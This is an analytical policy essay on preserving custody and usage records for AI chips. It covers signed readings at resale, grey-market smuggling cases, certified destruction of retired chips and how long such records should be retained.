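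Privacy is a stronger objection to usage records than to custody records. A list of which companies own which chips could reveal their expansion plans, but a detailed usage log would reveal much more. Local laws may also restrict what data foreign customers can send to the United States. Huizenga's amendment would require the department to explain how its rules apply in countries with such laws, but it leaves the solution to the department.

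These objections favour putting only custody records in a government registry. They do not justify losing the usage records, which the company that did the computing could keep privately until an inspector had a reason to ask for them.

### Splitting the records between two custodians

In one arrangement, a registry would hold the chip's custody history and add an entry at every transfer. Whoever ran the computation would keep the usage evidence, even after the chip was sold. A signed reading taken at the sale would link the two records and show where one company's responsibility ended.

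The procedure could work like this:

1. The registry sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reading as a new one.
2. The chip signs a message containing that number, its serial number and unique ID, its total running time, and the 32-byte fingerprint of its usage log.
3. The seller signs the message to accept responsibility for the period since the previous transfer.
4. The buyer takes another reading when it installs the chip, checks that the two agree, and signs the message too.
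5. The registry stores the message with the new owner's name and the date of the transfer.

The buyer's signature is useful because the two companies have opposite reasons to misstate the reading. Suppose a chip has run for 16,000 hours when A sells it to B. If the reading were 14,000, B would later have to explain 2,000 hours of A's work, so B should reject it. If it were 18,000, B could run the chip for 2,000 hours and leave A to account for them, so A should reject it. A few extra hours from testing the chip before delivery would not matter.

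Sellers and buyers could start with a simpler version, in which both sign a document listing the serial numbers, unique IDs and running time that Nvidia's chips already report. The full version would have to wait for firmware that keeps the usage log and signs the fingerprint.

Each message would be less than a kilobyte. Even if 10 million chips changed hands five times each, the registry would need about 50 gigabytes to store all the readings. The snapshots and transcripts would stay with the companies that made them.

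In 2031 the inspector would look up one of the 2,000 chips and learn that A had it in March 2027. A would produce its list of about 73 snapshot hashes for that chip, with their times. The inspector would recompute the fingerprint from the list and compare it with the one that A and B signed. If A had removed an entry or changed a time, the fingerprints would not match. Across all 2,000 chips there should be about 6,200 snapshots from that month, and the inspector could ask for a random selection of them along with the training transcript.

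### How the split would cope with the four cases

The arrangement works best when A sells the chips to B in another country, because A keeps its usage records under its own country's laws and B needs only the reading. The registry in A's country would have to send the custody history to the registry in B's country and keep a copy. If B's country had no registry, the custody history would still show when A controlled the chips, but it might miss later sales.

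It also works reasonably well when B is a competitor. B learns how long the chip ran, which it could mostly find out by switching the chip on, and gets a fingerprint that it cannot reconstruct A's snapshots from.

If A has something to hide, it can still delete its files, but it cannot invent a shorter log that matches the signed fingerprint or claim that B did the missing work. The inspector would know that A had failed to keep its records, but might never learn what the chips had computed. The penalty for missing records would therefore have to be severe enough that A gained little by deleting them. Regular escrow deposits would be safer for the largest clusters, where a single hidden run could matter most.

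The records are still most at risk if A goes bankrupt. The reading would survive in the registry, but the files needed to interpret it could be lost. A law could forbid the bankruptcy administrator to transfer A's chips until A's usage records were in escrow. The administrator would have a reason to comply, because creditors would want the money from the sale. The law would also need to put the cost of storing the records ahead of A's other debts, or the sale might be delayed because nobody would pay for storage.

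If the owner rents out its chips, the inspector has to take another step. If A had been a cloud company, its customer C would have the training transcript, and A would have billing records showing when C used the chips. The inspector would go from the registry to A and then to C, so A would have to keep its billing records as long as C had to keep its transcripts. Having both companies sign a reading for every short rental would be impractical, but they could sign one at the start and end of a lease that lasted months.

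A buyer and seller could also collude to falsify a reading, especially if the same people owned both. Readings signed by the chip itself would be harder to falsify. Until chips can sign their readings, the registry would need to test some chips itself and look more closely at sales between related companies.

Some transfers would happen without the seller's cooperation. A lender that repossessed A's chips might not get A's signature, so it should be able to take a reading with a registry official or independent auditor as witness. A broken chip could not produce a reading, but the registry could use the last one taken and treat the time since then as a gap. Regular readings during ownership would keep that gap short.

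Owners would also need a reason to report sales. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require operators of advanced chips to hold licences and each chip to verify its licence before connecting. If a licence belonged to one operator, an unregistered buyer could not lawfully use the chip. But blocking unlicensed chips from connecting would revive the fear of a kill switch. Refusing repairs and warranty cover for unregistered chips would be a milder penalty, though it would matter less to owners of old chips whose warranties had expired.

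## What happens to the records when chips move through grey markets?

Registries and signed readings both depend on someone reporting the sale. Sales on the grey market, meaning trade outside the maker's authorised channels, often go unreported.

Some grey-market trade is legal. If an American cloud company sells 50 H100s to an American university through a broker that Nvidia has never approved, nobody has broken export law, though the broker's invoice may be the only custody record. Diversion, by contrast, means sending chips to a country or buyer without the export licence the law requires.

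Export rules change, so an inspector needs the date of every transfer to tell whether it was legal. The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that since 19 November 2026 it has also required them for high-end chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for US-based companies and their subsidiaries. The same unlicensed sale to a Malaysian cloud company could have been lawful in October 2026 and a crime that December.

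Finding a chip in China does not prove it was diverted. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so some could have arrived before the controls began. The Commerce Department has also licensed some exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

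### How many chips have gone astray

Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so an older A100 counts as less than one and the newest chips count as more.

The low end is close to the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI traced through indictments and investigative reporting. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling, which is why it is so wide. At the high end, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

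Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, but trade figures can also disagree because countries classify or value goods differently. Some of the same servers may appear in the indictments, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

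An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*, 2025). Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same chips.

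Even Epoch AI's lowest figure, the equivalent of 290,000 H100s, is large enough to matter for usage records. The largest training run in Shavit's table needs about 4,030 H100s for a year, so 290,000 could handle about 72 such runs at once if their owners had connected them in large clusters. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, which would reduce the real capacity for large runs, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

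### Where the paper trail broke

The largest case became public in March 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. That would be nearly 13,000 chips at the $40,000 per chip that Zeoli assumes for an H100 and its share of the server, or fewer if the chips were newer, more expensive models.

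If the allegations are right, the manufacturer had a complete but false custody record, with a named customer, a delivery address and an audit. Prosecutors say the defendants staged non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors, and later for Commerce Department inspectors, after the real servers had left. Inspectors could not reliably detect the replicas by counting servers and reading labels. They could detect them by switching on each server and having its chips sign a random number, because a replica has no private key to sign with.

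One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* identifies the manufacturer as probably Super Micro Computer, which says it is not a defendant. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, will not stand trial until March 2027 (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

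A smaller case shows the chain breaking much nearer the start. *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) describes charges against four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly bought GPUs through a Florida company that claimed to be a real-estate business but never handled any property, then exported them with false paperwork and fake contracts. Prosecutors say 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

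In this account, accurate records of the chips ended while they were still in the United States. A registry that recorded only the first sale to an American buyer would have listed an American owner, and an inspector would have had no reason to look abroad.

In October 2026, prosecutors accused the owner of a California computer company of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. CyberScoop reports that in a case from December 2025, a Texas man named Hsu admitted guilt in a plea agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that another defendant in that case discussed giving the authorities false information about the final customer.

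The case against Megaspeed, which US authorities have been investigating since 2024, is at an earlier stage. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so it needs approval to obtain US exports and will probably not get it. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were, or would become, involved in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted anything.

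### Repairs outside the maker's network

Nvidia does not repair restricted products, according to its spokesman John Rizzo, quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. The owner of a smuggled H100 that fails must therefore find an independent repairer, take parts from another machine or do without, and Nvidia loses a chance to learn where the chip is.

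There is little good evidence about the size of this repair trade in China, but failure rates allow a rough estimate of demand. If 660,000 smuggled H100s failed at the 0.82% annual rate that the Delta supercomputer's operators recorded, about 5,400 would need repair or replacement each year. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the Delta rate is based on very few failures and smuggled chips may have been handled more roughly.

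When an independent repairer fixes a chip, it returns to service without an entry in Nvidia's files. If the repairer combined a working GPU with a board from a dead one, the board's serial number and the GPU's unique ID might also no longer match any pair that Nvidia had shipped. An inspector would need the repairer's notes to tell an honest repair from an attempt to disguise the chip.

### What evidence survives

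The last recorded holder's files are the obvious place to start an investigation, even if they contain lies. A false purchase order still shows who placed it, when, and for how many machines. Fortune (2026) reports that after the March indictment, the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Supermicro for documents about its customers, including the one at the centre of the case. A grand jury also sought documents, and Liaw's lawyer argued that they could help his defence. A retention rule should therefore bar both the seller and the buyer from destroying such files, since either could have reason to do so.

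The maker's shipping data are harder for a smuggler to reach. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In an indirect sale, Nvidia may know which chips went to a server assembler by serial number, but only the assembler can say which of those chips went into a particular customer's servers.

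Warranty data cover far fewer chips, because at a failure rate of 0.82% a year, only about 4% would fail within five years. For the other 96%, an empty warranty file could mean that the chip is working normally in Texas or that someone has smuggled it.

Some of the best evidence comes from outside the chip's records. In the Florida case, prosecutors cite more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. In the March case, surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replica servers. Such evidence can show that a shipment was suspicious, but it rarely links a serial number to a user.

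A recovered chip could help fill gaps in its records. Suppose a company claims a chip spent two years in a warehouse, but the chip's running-time total shows 15,000 hours. Two years contain 17,520 hours, so the chip must have been on for about 86% of that time, and the company's claim is false. The total would not show where the chip was running or for whom.

If the chip had kept a log under Shavit's scheme, it would also hold dated hashes from those two years. Whoever ran the chip would still have the matching snapshots and training transcripts, probably beyond the inspector's reach. Shavit's server-based design would be harder to evade, because a diverted chip would have to report to the server or stop working, unless its new owner had defeated the firmware.

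Smuggled chips that hold useful records are difficult to recover. Investigators can most easily seize chips before the smuggler's customer has used them, when they hold the least usage data. The 50 H200s that prosecutors want to confiscate in the Florida case, for example, never reached China.

### Four rules for a gap

Suppose a registry lists 200 H100s with a Malaysian data-centre company in 2027. In 2030 they turn up at an Indonesian university that bought them from a broker, and nobody can account for the three years in between. A rule has to work whether the university bought the chips honestly or the broker is a smuggler who used them in China for two years and is now selling them on.

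Shavit proposes that if chip precursors (the wafers and unpackaged chips that move between factories) go missing, the last recorded holder should be responsible. He does not apply this rule automatically to finished chips. If an owner loses a large number of those, he would have inspectors investigate whether the owner is lying.

Extending the rule to finished chips would protect the university and give the Malaysian company a strong reason to report its sales. But it would also punish the company if thieves took the chips, or if it sold them honestly to a buyer who never registered. The company's responsibility should therefore end once the registry has confirmed the buyer's identity and receipt of the chips. Smugglers could still use a front company as the last recorded holder and let it collapse. A refundable deposit on each chip would make this unprofitable only if it exceeded the profit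 from smuggling the chip.

**The present holder must explain the gap.** The university could produce its invoice and name the broker, but it could not know what the chips had computed in 2028, so it would fail a rule that demanded a full history. If the rule accepted an invoice as enough, a smuggler could forge one, and false documents feature in both indictments above. The rule would work better as a duty to check the registry before buying, which a buyer can do easily and an honest buyer has good reason to do.

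**The holder may re-register the chip under an amnesty.** The university would come forward, and the registry would regain track of the university's 200 chips. A smuggler's customer would come forward too, and a permanent amnesty would let smugglers promise buyers a clean registration later. The amnesty could cover only chips that disappeared before a published date, and only holders who named their supplier. The registry should permanently mark the gap in each chip's record so that the chip's history doesn't look complete. Prosecutors could still pursue whoever caused the gap.

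**The maker refuses service.** This option is closest to current practice, given Nvidia's policy on repairs. The university would have 200 chips that no authorised repairer would fix. Smugglers' customers presumably already expect that, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that many bought anyway. The policy's effect is hard to measure, because there might have been more smuggling without it. But a maker that refuses even to look at a chip also loses a chance to read its serial number and report where it has turned up.

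| Rule | Innocent buyer | Smuggler | Likely effect on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last recorded holder answers | Safe, though an earlier honest seller may suffer | Can hide behind a front company | More sellers report transfers |
| Present holder explains | Can show an invoice but not past use | Can forge an invoice | More buyers check before they pay |
| Amnesty | Gets a valid registration | May get one too, unless there is a cut-off date | Lost chips reappear, with a marked gap |
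| No service | Loses repairs and support | Loses little that it expected to have | Chips stay hidden for longer |

A combination would treat the university better than any of the four alone. The seller would be responsible for the chips until the buyer confirmed the transfer. A buyer who discovered a gap in the records would have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to register the chips and name the supplier without penalty. The maker would refuse service only to holders who would not register, but it would report the serial number whether or not they did. The smuggler in the example would then depend on the university never looking up the chips.

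The US government cannot make a holder in an uncooperative country, such as a company in China, register its chips, and the Chip Security Act's tracking would depend on the chip or its holder responding. For these chips, the realistic aim is to preserve evidence of the last lawful transfer and make them difficult to sell back into countries with a registry.

### Chips that predate the scheme

Most chips now in use have no usage history that even an honest owner could hand over. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (660,000 is about 3% of the total), and none of that hardware has kept a log of the kind Shavit describes.

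Shavit warns that governments may be unable to add the security features to older chips, or even to find those chips. He expects older chips to matter less as newer ones become more powerful. Until then, inspectors can't reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on the older, unlogged chips.

Zeoli's assumption that the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year gives an idea of how long this would take. If every new chip kept a log and owners retired none of the old ones, the unlogged share after four years would be

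$$\frac{1}{1.5^4} \approx 20\%$$

Unlogged chips would make up a smaller share of total computing power, because newer chips are faster. But a falling share does little to reduce the risk if the number of unlogged chips stays high. The 4,030 H100s in Shavit's example are only about one in 5,500 of the H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. Someone who wants to hide a training run might even pay extra for unlogged chips.

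Owners could register old chips with a starting entry that gave the serial number, unique ID, running time and date. The registry would mark everything earlier as "before the scheme" rather than as a gap, because nobody had a duty to keep records then. If an old chip first appeared after a deadline, the registry would record a gap. Inspectors could pay closer attention to owners with thousands of unlogged chips in one place. Shavit also suggests inspecting data centres that governments discover through other signals, which could reveal chips missing from the directory.

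The starting entry has a loophole, since a smuggled chip could join the registry as an old one. An A100 in a Chinese data centre might have arrived lawfully before October 2022, or it might be one of the 400 in the Florida case. The chip itself may not show which, but the maker's shipping list could, because it would link the serial number to a first customer and a date. At 200 bytes an entry, a list of 30 million chips would take 6 gigabytes. Governments could require makers and server assemblers to preserve these lists now, before anyone has agreed on a logging scheme.

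## How is the end of a chip proved, and what should be saved first?

An owner can hide a working chip from inspectors by falsely reporting that it has failed. Once the registry accepts the report, inspectors stop including the chip in their random samples, and the owner could keep using it in a building that nobody visits. To prevent this, the registry needs proof that the chip can never compute again. Before the chip is destroyed, someone also has to save its usage log, which would otherwise be lost.

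### What "retired" can mean

A company may mark a chip as retired in its inventory for several reasons, and most of them leave the chip usable or repairable.

| What happens to the chip | Could it compute again? | What happens to a log on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stores it | Yes, as soon as someone installs it | It stays on the chip |
| It fails | Often, after a repair | It may be unreadable |
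| It goes back to the maker | Yes, perhaps for another customer | The owner may erase it first |
| Someone strips it for parts | Yes, if the processor goes onto another board | It may stay with the old board |
| Someone shreds it | No | It is lost |

The P100s that Google Cloud retired in 2026 still worked, and the eBay listing for the decommissioned supercomputer included 9,600 A100s. A registry should therefore record whether a chip was retired or put up for sale, and keep it on the list until someone has proved that it was destroyed.

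Stored chips are fairly easy to check, because a rising running-time total shows that someone is using them. A chip returned to the maker needs a signed reading, as it would at a sale, and its replacement needs its own entry.

### Which number the record should name

A destruction record could identify the server, the board or the chip. The server's serial number is the most convenient to record but the least useful, because someone could remove the chips before sending the server to the shredder. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, and the record of the server's destruction would be accurate even if all eight were still intact.

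The board's serial number is better, but several GPUs may share it, and software may be unable to read a GPU's unique ID once the chip has failed. The registry should store all three numbers together when the chip enters service and update them after repairs. If the chip later fails, a technician can read the label and look up the matching ID.

### What a certificate of destruction proves

A disposal contractor commonly gives its customer a certificate of destruction. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-88 Revision 2, describes what such a record should contain. The July 2025 draft calls for the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, and how the result was verified. It also calls for the names, positions and signatures of the people who did the checking, with the date and place.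 NIST issued the final version that September, replacing guidance from 2014.

The guide is about protecting data, so a company could follow it and still leave a chip inspector without evidence. The draft lets organisations skip the certificate for large numbers of devices that hold data with very low confidentiality. Some companies might put AI chips in that group, since a chip's main memory loses its contents without power.

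Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn that certificates are of limited value if an organisation loses track of equipment before it reaches the disposal site. A certificate shows that someone sanitised a particular item, but not that the organisation sent every item it should have. Even 2,900 perfect certificates would not account for 100 missing chips, so the registry would have to compare the certificates with its own list.

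### The Morgan Stanley case

In 2016 Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm decommissioned two data centres, in New York State and Ohio. It hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data, according to *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the contract, a specialist firm would wipe the equipment and resell it. Morgan Stanley would receive inventories, certificates for anything the specialist destroyed, and 60% to 70% of the proceeds.

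The moving company soon stopped using the specialist. Without telling Morgan Stanley, it began selling the equipment to another firm, which believed it was already wiped. That firm issued "certificates of indemnification", in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the equipment and assumed the risk of loss. The moving company forwarded these to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction and kept charging for wiping. Morgan Stanley did not review them. The SEC found that a review would have shown that an unapproved firm was involved and that nobody was wiping the drives.

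The moving company sold about 4,900 items, including unwiped hard drives. Morgan Stanley found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed that he had bought some of the drives at an online auction and could read the data. In 2021 Morgan Stanley recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which together held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. Most of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order. The only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes had been destroyed was an email sent about 18 months afterwards, in which the sender provided no certificate and disputed the lot number.

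Morgan Stanley agreed to pay a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Resource Recycling reports that the Treasury Department had already fined the company $60 million and that the company had reached a $68.2 million legal settlement.

A smaller job in 2017 shows that serial numbers can fail to match even when the contractor destroys the equipment. The moving company supplied a certificate for 61 servers, but Morgan Stanley's rules required it to list each of the 244 hard drives inside them. The serial numbers on the corrected certificate did not match Morgan Stanley's records, because each drive had several serial numbers and the two companies had recorded different ones. Nobody could inspect the destroyed drives again, but Morgan Stanley eventually used information from the manufacturers to confirm that the numbers belonged to its drives.

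Morgan Stanley wanted its drives wiped, so it would have gained from reading the paperwork. An AI company that was hiding chips would want a false certificate, and the recycler might be willing to provide one. At Stoa's illustrative price of $25,860 each, 3,000 working H100s would be worth about $78 million, more than twice the SEC's penalty. Someone independent of both companies therefore has to check the destruction.

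### Why good security can destroy the evidence

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three levels of sanitisation. Clearing a device means overwriting the storage that users can normally reach, which protects against simple attempts to recover the data. Purging it makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable. Destroying it makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data.

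Physical damage does not always count as destruction in this sense, because a laboratory might still recover data from a drive that someone has bent, cut or shot a hole through. The draft even advises against shredding or pulverising storage devices that hold anything but the least sensitive data. A shredder is enough to stop a processor from computing, which is much easier than making data unrecoverable.

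The guide focuses on storage that keeps its contents without power. On a chip that followed Shavit's scheme, that storage would hold the log of hashes, so a careful security team would erase the record an inspector most wants to read.

The matching weight snapshots would also be at risk, because they would be on the owner's drives. If the owner had encrypted the drives, it could make the data unreadable by deleting the encryption key, typically in a fraction of a second. This is called cryptographic erase. The hashes might survive on the chips, but the inspector would have no snapshots to compare them with.

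It would be safer to copy the log elsewhere, check the copy, and then erase the whole chip than to erase everything except the log. The draft recommends sanitising a whole device over sanitising part of it, because it is hard to be sure that no sensitive data has spilled into the part the owner keeps.

The draft recognises that sanitising can destroy records that must be kept. It advises organisations to consult their records staff before sanitising anything, and gives a records management officer the job of warning them about files they must keep. US federal agencies also have to follow the Federal Records Act. A private AI company would need a similar legal duty to keep its usage records, because otherwise fear of a penalty like Morgan Stanley's would encourage it to erase them early.

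### The final reading and the steps after it

The owner has to save and check the evidence before anyone destroys the chip. A workable procedure would be:

1. **Read the log.** The registry takes the same signed reading as at a sale, and the owner copies the full log to the custodian that the rules specify.
2. **Have the reading countersigned.** An independent witness checks that the copied log matches the fingerprint. The owner and the witness then sign the reading.
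3. **Match the identifiers.** The witness compares the numbers in the reading with the label on the board and the registry's entry. They resolve any difference while the chip still exists.
4. **Erase the data.** The owner sanitises the chip. If it is also retiring the server, it moves any snapshots and training transcripts that it must keep before wiping the drives.
5. **Destroy the chip.** The witness watches the chip go into the shredder and checks that the remains include the processor as well as the board.
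6. **File the certificate.** The witness sends the registry a certificate with the chip's identifiers, the date, the place, the method and the final reading. The registry marks the chip as destroyed, so that it can raise an alarm if the same number turns up again.

Today's chips keep no usage log, so they could supply only part of the first step.

A chip that has failed might not be able to sign anything. If the fault is in the processor, a technician may still be able to read the memory that holds the log. Otherwise the registry would use the last regular reading, and the certificate should give the date of that reading. A dead device also cannot carry out an erase command, so destroying it may be the only way to protect the data.

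### Counting broken chips as working ones

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would be much stricter about broken chips. The institute is a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

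Under the draft treaty, a broken, surplus or decommissioned chip would count as a working one until the coalition's technical body had arranged for its destruction to be certified. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision, and they would need permission to salvage or resell the parts. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex.

Under this rule, an owner would gain little by falsely reporting that a chip had failed, because the chip would stay on the register and inspectors could still ask to see it. The rule also accounts for the fact that someone might repair the chip. The restriction on salvage would make it harder to move working processors out of a facility as scrap.

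But owners would have to store dead chips until an official was available, and they could lose the income from spare parts. The draft's article on chips does not specify who would bear these costs. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property, with compensation, when it brings chips into monitored facilities. Governments could extend this idea by buying broken chips and having them destroyed. They would have to set the price carefully, because an owner might break an old chip on purpose if the government paid more than a buyer would pay for it in working condition.

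The proposal has some precedent in arms control. Scher and colleagues note that countries have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Chips are far more numerous than factories and much easier to hide. The draft also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

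### What 3,000 falsely retired chips could compute

If an owner of 100,000 H100s reported that 3,000 of them failed in a year, that would be well above the roughly 820 failures expected at the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate. The difference would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove fraud, because the Delta rate is too uncertain.

If all 3,000 chips still work and the owner has moved them to a hidden data centre, they could do a lot of training. Scher and colleagues give an H100's maximum speed as 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At half that speed, 3,000 chips running for a year would perform

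$$3{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 4.7\times10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

The table shows how quickly they would reach several thresholds at the same speed.

| Threshold | Operations | Time needed by 3,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring under the draft treaty | 10<sup>22</sup> | About 2 hours |
| Ban under the draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 days |
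| Presumed systemic risk under the EU's AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | 78 days |
| Training run that needs 4,030 H100s for a year in Shavit's table | 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.7 years |

The owner would probably report the failures gradually to avoid attention. If the chips disappeared at an even rate, an average of 1,500 would be available during the first year, which would halve the total to about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. All 3,000 could run throughout the second year, along with any that the owner falsely retired in the meantime.

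### Witnessed and sampled destruction

Inspectors could prevent false retirement by witnessing the destruction of every chip. Shavit suggests that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site. At that rate, 3,000 chips would take three inspectors a year, although watching a chip being shredded might be quicker than fully inspecting it.

Sampling would take less work, but the owner would have to keep its failed chips in a sealed store until inspectors had chosen which ones to examine. If the owner shredded the chips first, inspectors could only sample its records.

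The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the smallest fraud they want to catch. Running at half speed for a year, 65 H100s could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If 65 of the 3,000 chips were missing from the store, inspectors would have to ask for about 104 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If all 3,000 were missing, the first request would reveal it. If any chip is missing without explanation, inspectors should do a full count.

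The inspectors should then watch the whole batch go to the shredder. Otherwise the owner could take the chips the inspectors had not chosen and have them repaired.

Inspectors must also check that the chips in the store are the right ones. A dead chip cannot sign a random number, so an owner could buy scrap boards, copy the labels from its working chips and put the scrap in the store, much as the Seagate fraudsters relabelled used drives. Inspectors could compare each sampled board with the maker's records, try to switch it on, and open a few to look for markings on the processor itself. They should sample more heavily from completely unresponsive chips, which are the easiest to fake. Where possible, owners should take the final reading when a chip first shows serious faults but can still sign.

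## When should the retention period start, and should records outlive the chip?

After a chip is destroyed, only records of its history remain. The registry has the custody entries and the final signed reading, a custodian has the copied log of hashes, and the companies that used the chip may still have weight snapshots and training transcripts. Lawmakers have to decide how many years these records must be kept and which event starts the count, a choice that can matter more than the number of years.

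### Four rules applied to one chip

Suppose a company uses a chip in a large training run that ends on 1 July 2026. It sells the chip on 1 July 2029, and the buyer has it shredded on 1 July 2034. The table compares four rules for the company's records of the run. The last two columns show whether each rule would still require the company to have the records if an investigator asked for them in January 2033 or January 2036.

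| Rule | Retention period | Records of the run expire | January 2033 | January 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-date rule | Five years from each record | July 2031 | No | No |
| Disposal rule | Five years after the holder parts with the chip | July 2034 | Yes | No |
| Life-plus-five rule | The chip's life and five more years | July 2039 | Yes | Yes |
| Life-only rule | The chip's life | July 2034 | Yes | No |

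The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) currently requires export records to be kept for five years under its record-keeping regulations, *Part 762*.

Now suppose the company never sells the chip and instead shreds it on 1 July 2027, a year after the run.

| Rule | Expiry if shredded in 2034 | Expiry if shredded in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Record-date rule | 2031 | 2031 |
| Disposal rule | 2034 | 2032 |
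| Life-plus-five rule | 2039 | 2032 |
| Life-only rule | 2034 | 2027 |

Under the life-only rule, the company could lawfully delete the records on the day it shredded the chip, so it could get rid of evidence by destroying hardware. This would be expensive with new chips, since the 4,030 H100s in Shavit's example would be worth about $104 million at Stoa's illustrative price. But a company facing criminal charges might accept that loss, and it would lose very little if the chips were near the end of their lives.

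Early shredding also makes the records expire seven years sooner under the life-plus-five rule. None of the four rules would then guarantee that the records still existed in January 2033. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the company to keep the records until ten years after the end of the run or five years after the chip's destruction, whichever is later. The records would then last until 2036 after early shredding and until 2039 otherwise.

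US export rules already combine start dates in this way. BIS's five-year retention period runs from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or transfer within a country, and the end of the transaction. Because only known transfers count, an exporter that avoids learning about resales can delete its records sooner. A chip registry could remove that advantage by notifying past holders of each transfer.

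### What each clock depends on

The record-date rule is the easiest to follow, because every file has a date and nobody needs to know where the chip is. It also works for a cloud tenant that never owned the chip. But for training records, the count should start at the end of the run. Otherwise the records from the opening months of a year-long run would expire first, and an inspector needs those. Shavit warns that a cheat could present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. He suggests making every run start from random weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short seed. The inspector could not use that check if the beginning of the transcript had been deleted.

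The disposal rule gives the seller some control over the deadline. A company that sold its chips the day after the run could delete the records in July 2031, the same as under the record-date rule. Lawmakers would also have to define disposal for companies that rent chips, perhaps as the end of the rental contract.

Both rules based on the chip's life require someone to tell the seller when a stranger destroys the chip, possibly years later and in another country. US export law has a narrow precedent in BIS's rules, which require companies with certain Treasury licences for exports to Libya to record the date when the goods are used up or destroyed there. But those companies are tracking their own exports, whereas a chip may have had three owners since the seller sold it.

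If the chip disappears into the grey market, it may never have a destruction date, in which case the seller's duty to keep records would never end. A law that ties the retention period to the chip's life would therefore need an upper limit, such as 20 years from the end of the run.

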